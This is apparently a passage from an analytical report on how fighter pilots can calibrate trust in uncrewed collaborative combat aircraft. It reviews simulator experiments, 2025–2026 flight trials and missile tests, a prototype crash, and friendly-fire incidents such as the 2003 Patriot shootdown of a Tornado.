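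In both experiments the researchers decided which machine would fail, and its failure had no bearing on the others, so distrusting the others was a mistake. In a real formation, one aircraft's failure may be a reason to distrust the rest. If a CCA lags because its engine is weak, the pilot should go on trusting the other three. But if it lags because the software misjudges how fast she turns, all of them will probably lag the next time she makes a similar turn, and she should trust them all less. She can rarely tell the two causes apart from the cockpit. It would help if aircraft reported their own mechanical faults and squadrons heard quickly about software faults found elsewhere.

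### How many aircraft one pilot can manage

Span of control is the number of machines one person can supervise. It depends partly on reliability, since the laboratory's pilots had to work harder with an aircraft that made errors. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, cite earlier research that put the limit at four drones. With more than four, an operator in active control had to leave drones waiting too long or lost track of the situation. The paper also cites a finding that a drop in reliability reduces trust more when the operator has more drones.

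In one experiment, 28 people each searched a simulated Houston for tornado survivors and delivered supplies to them, using four drones on some missions and eight on others. Results were significantly worse with eight drones. But the researchers also enlarged the search area on those missions, from 1.85 to 3.60 square miles, so each drone had about the same ground to cover. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of supervising more drones from the effect of searching a larger area.

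A limit of four drones could be too low for CCAs, because Hartzler and colleagues' participants set waypoints for every drone, which mission autonomy should do for the pilot. It could also be too high, because the participants were not flying a fighter at the same time.

In *Human Performance Modeling*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Andrews (2020) used a computer model to predict that a pilot could command up to three drones while flying their own aircraft against four enemies, with an acceptable workload. The model assumed that the pilot would combine several ways of controlling the drones, including steering them, directing their attacks and leaving some of the tactics to software. In the model, workload peaked when the pilot had the most to communicate, and Andrews warned that communication might suffer or come late during air-to-air fighting.

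This estimate was calculated from data from an earlier simulator study, including how often pilots overrode a drone or repeated an order, and was not tested with pilots. Pilots who had just watched a drone fail would probably override it more often, and their workload would rise above the average the model predicts. Three drones may therefore be a reasonable number when the drones work as expected, but too many when they don't.

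### Good and bad advice in an F-16 simulator

CAE, a flight simulator and training company, has tested people who command drones while flying their own aircraft. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, recruited 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each sat in an F-16 simulator with a tablet in the cockpit and used four CCAs to find and attack enemy air defences. The experiment had four missions of up to 15 minutes each.

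On each mission the CCAs' sensors picked up five possible targets, some of them decoys. Software combined the readings from the four aircraft into one confidence score for each target, and under the rules of engagement, a score above 80% counted as advice to attack. The experimenters made some of the scores misleading. Participants could check the combined score against the readings from each CCA, and after each decision they were told whether they had been right. On two missions they also had to steer around fishing boats that turned hostile.

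Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet whenever they liked, and the control blinked after 45 seconds to prompt a rating. Hartzler and colleagues had developed this method, called the Continuous Online Numerical Score, for the tornado experiment so that they could record trust without stopping the task. Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings made soon after a report.

Trust averaged 3.82 on the two missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 on the two with mostly bad advice, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (F(1, 84) = 69.53, p < .01). People also followed the advice more often when it was good, and identified more targets correctly. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, by contrast, people hardly changed their behaviour when a gauge showed that the drone was performing worse. The prompt reports in the mission study probably helped people adjust, but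 a pilot in combat may not learn for hours, or ever, whether she hit a radar or a decoy.

Scielzo and Lin also concluded that the accuracy of early advice anchored trust for the whole mission. People trusted a sequence of three good recommendations followed by two bad ones about as much as five good ones. They distrusted the reverse sequence about as much as five bad ones. If first impressions do last that long, a pilot could trust a CCA too much later in a mission because it started well.

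However, each mixed mission had three recommendations of one kind, good or bad, and two of the other, so people who simply judged the advice by its average would have produced a similar pattern. A mission with two good recommendations followed by three bad ones would have helped separate the explanations. The paper's design table lists that sequence for one mission and five bad recommendations for another, but the text describes both missions differently, and the results fit the text.

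The in-cockpit score is less useful for predicting performance than Scielzo and Lin suggest in their discussion. They found that the score correlated positively with how well people identified targets and how often they followed advice, but neither correlation was significant. A longer questionnaire that participants completed after each mission did correlate significantly with both (r = 0.41 for accuracy and r = 0.48 for following advice). In the discussion, they nevertheless state that both the score and the questionnaire were related to performance. CAE funded the study, employs both authors, and helped develop the score, so an independent test would be worth having.

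Even the questionnaire's correlations may be weak evidence that trust affects what people do, because good advice would raise both trust and accuracy even if trust had no effect.

The heart-rate evidence is weaker still. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors, and experimenters' mistakes lost more data, so only the pilots' heart rates were usable. These differed significantly in the 30 seconds before and after a report, but the average difference was less than a tenth of the usual variation, too small for a cockpit system to use to measure trust. Scielzo and Lin also expected higher workload to harm performance, but found this on only one of the four missions. They suspected that the boats had not been demanding enough.

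The military pilots scored higher than the novices on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). They were about 17 years older on average, so the difference could reflect age or the kind of pilot who volunteers for a CCA study. Still, the scores suggest that not all pilots distrust automation.

The experiment did not test the pull-down effect, because people rated the system as a whole, as the combined score made it natural to do. When software merges the readings of four aircraft into one number, the pilot can only trust or distrust all four together, unless she opens the separate readings. If one CCA has a faulty sensor, the combined number hides its error.

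### Tablet, built-in display or voice

According to Trevithick, touchscreens like CAE's tablet have so far received the most attention as a way to give CCAs orders, and the choice has been much debated. Adding a separate tablet to an older fighter should be easier than changing its main displays. Scielzo and Lin chose the F-16 partly to see whether older jets could command CCAs. But a tablet takes the pilot's eyes away from the sky and shows her wingmen separately from her radar picture, so she has to combine the two in her head. A built-in display can put everything on one map, as long as the map does not become too crowded to read.

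Touchscreens work poorly in a hard turn. At 7 g, a four-kilogram arm feels like it weighs 28, and the pilot has to touch the right spot on a shaking screen. If Eagle One's wingmen were CCAs and she had to approve a shot while breaking left, she would need a control on the stick or throttle, where her hands already are. That control would also need to make clear which of her four wingmen needed approval.

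Voice commands leave the pilot's hands and eyes free, and pilots already direct human wingmen by radio. But the software would have to understand a pilot who is straining to stay conscious, and tell her orders apart from everything else she says on the radio. Voice orders would also compete with calls to other people at the busiest moments, since Andrews found that workload peaks with communication.

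Scielzo and Lin argue that an interface with several kinds of input would be more flexible and robust than touch alone, though they acknowledge that it is complicated to build. Their experiment tested only touch, so it offers no comparison. The F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026 had only one aircraft to manage. Pilots seem likely to use a mix of inputs, with the tablet or main display for orders that aren't urgent, such as searching an area, and the stick or voice for anything that has to happen within seconds. Designers would need to test this mix with several CCAs requiring decisions at once.

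### Training aircrew to check a drone's proposals

Better controls let the pilot give orders faster, but the pilot still has to judge what the drone has found. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, tested whether training could make that judgment faster and more accurate. Forty French military aircrew, with an average age of about 24, flew a 15-minute low-level route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds they saw an image like one from a targeting pod, showing a target and a reference point, and had ten seconds to say whether a statement of where one lay relative to the other was correct.

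Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer on 160 similar problems. After each answer, the computer showed whether they were right and displayed a compass lined up with the picture. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again the next day.

| | Trained: before | Trained: after | Untrained: before | Untrained: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
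| Time to answer | 7.5 s | 6.0 s | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |
| Rated workload | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

The trained group improved significantly more in both accuracy and speed. Half the statements were true, so guessing would be wrong about half the time, and before training neither group did better than that. If people guess when they don't know, the trained group knew the answer about half the time on the second day, compared with about one time in seven for the untrained group.

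Workload fell by about the same amount in both groups, probably because everyone had got used to the simulator. Pilots can therefore become much better at a task without finding it easier, so a commander who asked only how busy they felt would miss the benefit of training.

Training saves more time as the number of wingmen grows. If each CCA sent one proposal every 90 seconds, and answers took as long as on the second day, answering four CCAs would take 26% of a trained pilot's time and 31% of an untrained pilot's. With eight, the figures would be 53% and 63%. Even a trained pilot with eight CCAs would spend about half the mission answering proposals while also flying close to the ground.

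A pilot whose judgments are wrong one time in four is also a weak check on a reliable machine. Suppose a CCA's proposals are right 95 times in 100, and the pilot judges right and wrong proposals equally well, with 75% accuracy. She would catch about four of the five bad proposals but reject about 24 good ones, making about 25 mistakes in all. Approving everything would produce five. Her check is still worthwhile if attacking a wrong target is more than about six times as bad as passing up a right one, which may well be true when the wrong target is a house. French doctrine can require a person to decide on lethal force regardless of this comparison.

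The experiment did not simulate drones, and the proposals were wrong half the time. Aircrew who received mostly sound proposals might stop looking for the bad ones, so the training would need testing with realistic error rates. The second flight came only a day after the training, and the untrained group did nothing in between, so it is unclear how long the skill lasts or whether other kinds of practice would have worked as well.

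### Drowning in data

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that unless the service was careful, it would "risk drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. He was speaking on a panel at I/ITSEC, the training and simulation conference where CAE had presented its experiments. Trevithick reports that Cropsey said the mental load on operators was already overwhelming and that the Air Force would be failing them if it did not find technology to relieve it.

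Cropsey offered no measurements, but his office buys the aircraft, and he was describing an unsolved problem six months after the Air Force ordered them into production. He wanted the pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive, and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. He also wanted the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulation before putting people at risk.

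A simple interface depends on software to select what the pilot sees. CAE's confidence score, for example, combines the sensor readings of four aircraft into one number. When that number was wrong, people did worse at telling targets from decoys, even though they could open the readings behind it. An error in such a summary can mislead the pilot about all four wingmen at once, even when each one is working properly. The Air Force would therefore have to test the summarising software as strictly as the software that flies the wingmen, and give the pilot a quick way to see which aircraft a warning or target came from.

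## What flight trials of mixed formations have tested

Most experiments on supervising several wingmen have used simulators, where a mistake cannot cause a real collision. Crewed fighters have also flown with real uncrewed jets, and these trials became frequent in 2026. In some, a fighter pilot gave the uncrewed jet its orders. In others, the aircraft only shared the same airspace, so the pilot relied on the uncrewed jet for little except keeping its distance. Companies and air forces tend to call both kinds teaming, but only the first can show much about how a pilot relies on a wingman.

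### Stand-in aircraft under a fighter pilot's orders

In the early trials, the Air Force and its contractors used older uncrewed jets in place of CCAs, including the XQ-58A Valkyrie, which Kratos developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo*, a Valkyrie accompanied two F-35s in 2024 and carried out electronic attack (jamming or deceiving enemy radars and radios).

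In 2025, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58 Valkyrie drones in simulated air combat. FlightGlobal's *F-15E and F-16C fighters control four XQ-58s in US Air Force tests* called this a significant advance because most work on collaborative combat aircraft had paired them with newer fighters. Airforce Technology mentions lower workload only as a possible benefit and does not report which decisions the drones' software made. The F-16C's part of the trial is the better test of one pilot with two wingmen, because an F-15E carries a second crew member who could have shared the work.

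In October 2025 an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone made by General Atomics, over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The pilot used a tablet that sent orders through new L3Harris radios on both aircraft. General Atomics paid for the flight, and its spokesman called the mission "hypothetical", according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, told TWZ that its own engineers had led the flight.

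Lockheed Martin (2025) praised "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit". Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, had flown in a jet with a tablet before this trial and found it "really hard" to both fly the aircraft and think about the drone. Neither remark was supported by a measurement. Atwood's is a little more persuasive because his own company had been developing tablet controls.

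General Atomics announced a second F-22 and MQ-20 flight on 23 February 2026, this time from Edwards Air Force Base. The F-22 carried the government's autonomy software, and the pilot could order the drone to manoeuvre, change its route, fly a patrol or engage simulated threats, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). General Atomics said the drone used its own sensors to make independent decisions, but gave no example of such a decision.

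Accounts differ on how the pilot entered the orders. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that software on the F-22 had replaced the tablet. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) places the pilot's interface aboard the MQ-20, probably by mistake. If the pilot was still tapping a screen, running the software on the F-22 would have done little to free her hands and eyes.

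### Flying with a CCA without commanding it

The first CCA flights under mission autonomy had no fighter pilot in charge. On 12 February 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-42A had flown with Collins Aerospace's software as part of a test of a common government standard for autonomy software. Air Force Times reports that the jet carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. The flight showed that the software could keep working for about as long as a mission might last. It showed much less about how a pilot would rely on the software, because a ground operator does not also have to fly a fighter.

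Both CCA prototypes then flew beside crewed fighters. Anduril released a photograph of a YFQ-44A with an F-35 and said the flight took place during an exercise in July 2026. General Atomics released an undated photograph of a YFQ-42A with an F-35A and an F-15E. D'Urso (2026), in *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35 Lightning II and F-15E Strike Eagle*, points out that the fighter pilots were not controlling the drones, which flew under their own mission autonomy. General Atomics' *FQ-42 Vengeance Finds New Home at Creech Air Force Base* (2026) describes the company's formation flights as preparation for fighter pilots to control the drones.

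General Atomics also claims that F-35 pilots have controlled some of its jets, but its release gives no dates or results. The Marine Corps has teamed F-35Bs with Valkyries for missions against enemy air defences, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*.

In July the Air Force also took YFQ-44As to a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base. The Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs, flew several sorties with crewed aircraft in the local airspace and ran simulated scenarios, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that the unit's crews also practised refuelling and relaunching the aircraft and loading inert missiles. Much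 of the exercise therefore tested ground crews, whom pilots rely on to get a wingman back in the air.

Boeing's MQ-28 took part in Valiant Shield, a multinational exercise in the western Pacific, in June 2026. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing's MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft in Valiant Shield* (2026), Boeing said the MQ-28 operated with the F-35A, F-35B and F-15EX, as well as radar, reconnaissance and jamming aircraft. "Operated with" could mean that a fighter pilot directed the MQ-28 through a mission, or only that the aircraft exchanged data. ExecutiveBiz does not report who gave the orders or which decisions the software made.

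On 26 October 2026 several CCAs using Shield AI's Hivemind software flew as a group and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not disclose the number or type of aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The flight tested whether the drones could coordinate, which would matter to a pilot who wanted to give one order to a group, but not whether the pilot could tell what the group was doing.

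### Tactical control, step by step

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded an actual CCA for the first time, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The Air Force called the flight a demonstration of airborne tactical control, which here meant telling a single YFQ-44A what to do during the mission while its software did the flying. Anduril had already tested the link in simulation, with real hardware and on the aircraft.

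The Air Force did not disclose the exact manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or the software, according to Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. An invented example shows how such control could work:

1. Eagle One, now flying an F-22, selects her CCA and orders it to patrol to the north and watch for enemy fighters.
2. The mission autonomy interprets the order. It chooses a track, a height, a speed and a direction for the sensors, and it checks that the jet will stay clear of other aircraft and have enough fuel to get home.
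3. The jet flies the track, and the software adjusts it as the situation changes.
4. The jet reports its position, what it is doing and anything that it has found.

ExecutiveGov and Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, report that an F-22 pilot sent high-level directives, software interpreted them, and the YFQ-44A performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Neither describes what the YFQ-44A sent back. In the February flight with the MQ-20, the two aircraft exchanged messages continuously, according to Air Force Times.

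The report matters because a wrong interpretation can look correct for several minutes. If Eagle One orders a patrol forty miles to the north, she may mean forty miles north of wherever she goes, while the software sets the patrol at a fixed place on the map. Both readings put the CCA in the same place at first. After ten minutes at 500 knots, she could be more than 80 nautical miles from where she gave the order, while the CCA still patrols the original location. A reply of only "accepted" would hide the mistake, but if the CCA sent back the track it planned to fly, she could catch it before it mattered.

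She also has to notice that the track is wrong, which takes time and attention. Designers could ask her to approve every plan, but that would bring back some of the workload that high-level orders are meant to remove. They might ask for approval only when an order has two plausible meanings, but the software would then have to recognise the ambiguity. A demonstration with a few rehearsed orders is unlikely to show whether the software can do that.

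### The first missile shots

The Air Force announced on 15 July 2026 that the YFQ-44A had fired a real missile at a virtual target. It had first flown the jet with inert missiles to check its handling, then checked in simulation that the jet carried out an operator's commands to the weapon precisely, according to *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service.

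The shot could therefore test whether the missile left the jet safely and whether the launch sequence worked. Nothing fired back, and the shot could not show whether the jet would find a hidden enemy or whether the missile would hit one that was turning away.

The Air Force said in the release that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator alone decides whether to fire. General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, said in the same release that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are consistent if a person approves each shot and the software then carries out the launch, but not if a pilot can set conditions in advance and the jet fires whenever they are met.

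A pilot under attack who had set the conditions for firing beforehand would not have to approve a shot in the middle of a hard turn, but she would have to trust the CCA to recognise when those conditions were met. The release does not explain what "pilot-defined parameters" covers, although the Air Force's stated policy suggests that the pilot would approve each shot.

By 1 December 2026 a YFQ-42A had also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, also reported the test. Carrying missiles internally helps the jet avoid radar, but to fire one it must open its doors and push the missile out into fast-moving air. The shot was a useful test of that mechanism but adds little evidence about the jet's judgement.

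Boeing announced in December 2025 that an MQ-28 had destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile, in a test that included a crewed F/A-18F and an E-7A radar aircraft. Steve Parker, the head of Boeing's defence business, said after Valiant Shield that the company had proved the MQ-28 "combat capable". The test supports part of that claim, since the aircraft and missile worked together against a real flying target. But the target drone did not set a trap or attack the crewed aircraft, so the test cannot show how the MQ-28 would behave against an enemy that did.

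### The crash of a YFQ-42A

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, destroying the aircraft but hurting nobody. *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, by Ryan, reports that General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it balances. Both affect how strongly an aircraft responds to its controls, so an autopilot with the wrong values can command too much or too little movement, and there is little time to correct this close to the ground.

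In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander said the fault lay in a high-performance autopilot newly designed for the prototype. General Atomics changed the software, and the YFQ-42A returned to flight after safety reviews. Because General Atomics built the aircraft, an independent investigation would be stronger evidence than its own explanation.

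The crash is poor evidence about how well a YFQ-42A would interpret orders, because the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy. A leader still depends on both, since a wingman that crashes on take-off can't help her, even if it understands her orders.

A pilot who heard about the accident would have had good reason to doubt every YFQ-42A until the company fixed the fault, because the others presumably used the same autopilot. She would have had much less reason to doubt a YFQ-44A, which another company designed. But the rumours about Auto-GCAS suggest that pilots may not make such distinctions, particularly when the two jets have nearly the same name and can carry software from the same supplier.

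### What the flights show about trust

The table sets out the main trials and missile shots. "Not reported" means that the accounts cited above do not give the information.

| Date | Aircraft | Who gave the orders | What the software did | Threats and weapons | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Four XQ-58As, an F-16C and an F-15E | Fighter pilots | Not reported | Simulated air combat | Air Force |
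| October 2025 | MQ-20 and F-22 | F-22 pilot, by tablet | Flew a mock mission | Simulated | General Atomics, Lockheed Martin |
| December 2025 | MQ-28, F/A-18F and E-7A | Not reported | Not reported | Real missile, target drone | Boeing |
| February 2026 | MQ-20 and F-22 | F-22 pilot, through software on the F-22 | Flew patrols and manoeuvres, used its sensors | Simulated | General Atomics |
| February 2026 | YFQ-42A | Ground operator | Carried out commands for over four hours | None reported | Air Force |
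| June 2026 | MQ-28, F-35s, F-15EX and others | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Boeing |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A and F-35 | Not the F-35 pilot | Ran its own mission autonomy | None reported | Anduril |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44As and crewed aircraft at Creech | Not reported | Flew simulated scenarios | Inert missiles | Air Force |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A | Human operator approved the shot | Carried out the launch sequence | Real missile, digital target | Air Force |
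| Undated, probably summer 2026 | YFQ-42A, F-35A and F-15E | Not the fighter pilots | Ran its own mission autonomy | None reported | General Atomics |
| October 2026 | YFQ-44A and F-22 | F-22 pilot | Interpreted broad orders | Simulated | Air Force |
| October 2026 | Several CCAs | Not reported | Flew as a group, practised long-range tactics | Practice | Shield AI |
| Reported December 2026 | YFQ-42A | Not reported | Not reported | Real missile, digital target | Air Force |

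The trials show that a fighter pilot can send an order to an uncrewed jet in flight and that the jet can carry it out. This was uncertain beforehand because it required new radios, new software and a way to put both into an older fighter. A commander deciding whether to keep funding the programme could reasonably count each flight as progress.

A pilot deciding whether to rely on the machine needs to know how often it fails, and the flights provide very little evidence of that. Only the October 2026 flight had a fighter pilot commanding an actual CCA. By the formula for clean records, one success in one trial leaves a failure rate of up to 95% plausible. Adding the two MQ-20 flights would lower the limit to 63%, but the MQ-20 is a different aircraft and the pilots used different interfaces. The pilots probably gave many orders on each flight, which would make the record stronger, but the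 companies and the Air Force have not said how many.

None of the accounts includes a measurement of the pilots' trust. Gaze tracking, which DARPA used in its dogfighting programme, could have shown how often the F-22 pilots checked on the MQ-20 drone. Their trust would still have been hard to interpret, because if the drone had mishandled a simulated threat, the only consequence would have been a failed demonstration.

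The accounts also describe no surprises or jamming. A pilot who has rehearsed a flight knows which orders she will give and roughly what the drone should do, so she may spot a mistake sooner than she would in combat. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and interrupted communications among the conditions the Air Force still needs to test. The F-22 makes communication harder even without an enemy, because it limits its radio transmissions to stay hidden. FlightGlobal notes that this has restricted its communications even with other crewed aircraft. A CCA flying at 500 knots would travel more than eight nautical miles for each minute its leader stayed silent, following an order that might no longer make sense.

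Nearly all the information about these trials comes from the manufacturers or the Air Force, who choose what to announce. If a drone carried out each order correctly 80% of the time, it would complete a flight of five orders without a mistake about one time in three. A company that flew three times and announced only the successful flight would issue the same press release as one whose drone never failed. There is no sign that any of these companies did this, but readers of their announcements could not tell. The YFQ-42A crash did become public, but a crash is much harder to leave out of an announcement than a misread order.

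The Creech exercise is the most promising source of better evidence. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which judges whether equipment works for the people who will use it, observed the flights and collected data. Its commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said such exercises could inform decisions about fielding the aircraft much earlier than the usual process does. MeriTalk reports no findings from the exercise. Even without publishing classified details, the center could tell squadrons how many orders the pilots and operators gave, how many the aircraft misread and how many of those mistakes a person caught.

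Testers would need to record a large number of orders. If a pilot gave 20 orders on each of 15 flights and the aircraft misread none of the 300, a misreading rate of about 1% would still be plausible, even if each order counted as a separate trial. At that rate, a pilot giving 20 orders a mission would have at least one misread on nearly one mission in five. Testers should also break the link or cause the drone to make a mistake without warning the pilot, to see whether she is checking the drone's work sensibly.

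Rapid software updates make this kind of record harder to build. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Engineers could then fix a misread order within hours instead of months, but the 300 orders would be spread across as many as 15 versions of the software. Testers could repeat a fixed set of orders in simulation after every update and reserve the flights for checking the simulation's accuracy. Pilots would also need to know which version their wingman was running and what had changed since they last flew with it.

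## Whether a robot will protect the pilot and the mission

A pilot who relies on a wingman for protection needs it to notice a threat, identify it, warn her, get to where it can help, and then shoot the attacker or draw its fire, possibly while the enemy jams the radio. The published accounts of flight trials describe no surprise attacks, so most of the evidence about protection comes from other machines, including air-defence batteries, remotely piloted aircraft and a Russian drone that its own side apparently shot down.

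If every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. A wingman that manages each of the five steps nine times in ten protects its leader 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Making it perfect at noticing attackers raises that only to 66%. If it then identifies attackers correctly only six times in ten, the figure falls to 44%. This calculation underestimates the leader's chances in one respect, because a good warning may save the leader even if nobody fires a shot. Still, a machine that is far better than a person at one step can be the worse wingman overall if it is weaker at another.

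### Noticing the attacker

A human wingman gets tired and divides his attention among his own flying, his leader, his fuel and the sky. A machine can search in every direction for as long as its sensors work, so in theory a robot has its clearest advantage at this step.

Uncrewed aircraft have already done a great deal of watching for other people. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Predator and the Reaper, armed aircraft flown by crews on the ground, played a part in 50,301 of 61,723 strikes (81%) in the air campaign against Islamic State. They launched only 7% of the strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016, so they mostly helped by finding targets for others. However, people were watching the video, the targets were on the ground, and the aircraft did not have to look out for enemy fighters. The record is evidence that people can keep watch through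 uncrewed aircraft, but it is little evidence that software can keep watch for them.

The drones' cameras also had a narrow field of view, which crews compared to looking through a soda straw. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that a person in a cockpit takes in the surroundings far faster than a remote pilot, but treats this as an engineering problem that better drones can solve.

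A wingman's cameras would have the same trade-off. Suppose a camera has 4,000 pixels across its picture, and a fighter ten metres wide is ten nautical miles away. If the camera covers 90 degrees, wide enough for six cameras to cover the whole sky, the fighter is between one and two pixels wide. If it covers five degrees, the fighter is about 25 pixels wide, but the camera sees less than a thousandth of the sky at a time. Designers can use wide cameras to detect an aircraft and a narrow one to examine it, and can add radar or data from other aircraft. Even if the wingman monitors its sensors without interruption, its software still has to choose where to point the best one.

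### Friend or enemy

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a U.S. Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the track an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They received no reply, and the track met all the criteria for a missile, so they fired. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded that they had followed their rules for self-defence.

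The Tornado's IFF had failed, and in a ministerial statement recorded in Hansard (2004), the British government also blamed the wide criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the Patriot crew acted on the computer's recommendation. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, cite research that attributed the Patriot shootings to crews trusting the system so much that it became fully autonomous in practice, although a person had to fire. CNAS (2017) calls the causes a complex mix of human and machine failures, which fits the British findings better than overtrust alone, because the IFF failure did not depend on how much the crew trusted the system.

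A silent transponder is weak evidence of an enemy when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery, one in 200 has a failed transponder, and the enemy fires a single anti-radiation missile. Six tracks will be silent, and five of them will be friends. Now suppose the battery also requires a track to move like a missile, but its criteria are so wide that one silent friend in five meets them. On average, one friend and one missile will pass both tests, so each time a crew follows the rules and fires, it has an even chance of firing at a friend. Narrower criteria would spare more friends but would let through a missile that flew unusually.

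People make these mistakes too. The Patriots also shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White, and in a third incident an American jet fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 a U.S. Navy ship mistook a Super Hornet over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down. Both airmen ejected safely.

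Moscioni, who flew the Navy's EA-18G jamming aircraft, writes in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) that a pilot must be able to trust a CCA to fight with sound technique, keep clear of friendly aircraft, and target the correct enemy. A CCA should have more information for identifying a contact than a Patriot battery did, since it can move to view the contact from another side and compare it with the positions that friendly aircraft share. But its leader may receive only the conclusion. If a CCA sends Eagle One a symbol labelled "hostile" and requests approval for a shot, she is in much the same position as the Patriot crew, and her approval adds little unless she can check the label against other information.

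A wrong label is harder to trace when the software learned to classify from data. In 2003, investigators could read the Patriot's classification criteria and see that they were too broad. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that a similar error can now be in training data and model weights rather than in a written rule.

Judging another aircraft's intent is harder still. A fighter that turns towards the leader may be attacking, fleeing someone else, or luring the wingman away from the leader. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that Chinese strategists aim to "hide the real and inject the false", and ask how anyone could train a machine to doubt its inputs, or even its own training. Software tests for deception would help until the enemy worked them out. They therefore propose posting electronic-warfare specialists near the front to check how the aircraft responded to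 new signals and to update them. That might take hours rather than the months such updates have taken, but it would not help the first pilot to face a new trick.

### Warning her and getting into position

A CCA could show an attacker's bearing and distance in its leader's helmet display almost instantly, while a human wingman needs a second or two to say "break left". That time matters because a missile fired from two miles behind arrives in about 12 seconds. But a wingman's tone can also convey how sure he is, which a symbol can't do unless the designers include a measure of confidence that the pilot can read at a glance. No published trial has measured how quickly or how correctly pilots respond to a CCA's warnings.

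Distance may be a bigger problem. Eagle Two flew about a mile and a half from his leader. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* (2025), Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a Navy fighter tactics instructor, expects that pilots may never see their CCAs, which could be dozens or hundreds of miles away. At 500 knots, a CCA forty miles ahead would need almost five minutes to get back to its leader. It might still protect her by finding an enemy before he got near her, but it could do nothing about one already behind her.

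Jbeily wants CCAs to earn trust as pilots do, by behaving in a "predictable" and "standardized" way that the leader can question in the debriefing. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that an enemy who discovers standardized countermeasures can exploit them. They were writing about jamming, but the same would be true of tactics. If a CCA always turns towards the nearest attacker, an enemy can send one fighter to draw it away and another to attack the leader.

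Pairs of human pilots handle this conflict by fixing who is engaged and who is supporting, and letting the wingman choose how to attack. Software could work the same way, choosing at random among several good attacks while never breaking the rules that keep the leader safe. The leader would have to accept a wingman whose exact moves she could not predict, and testers would have more behaviour to check.

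### When the enemy jams the link

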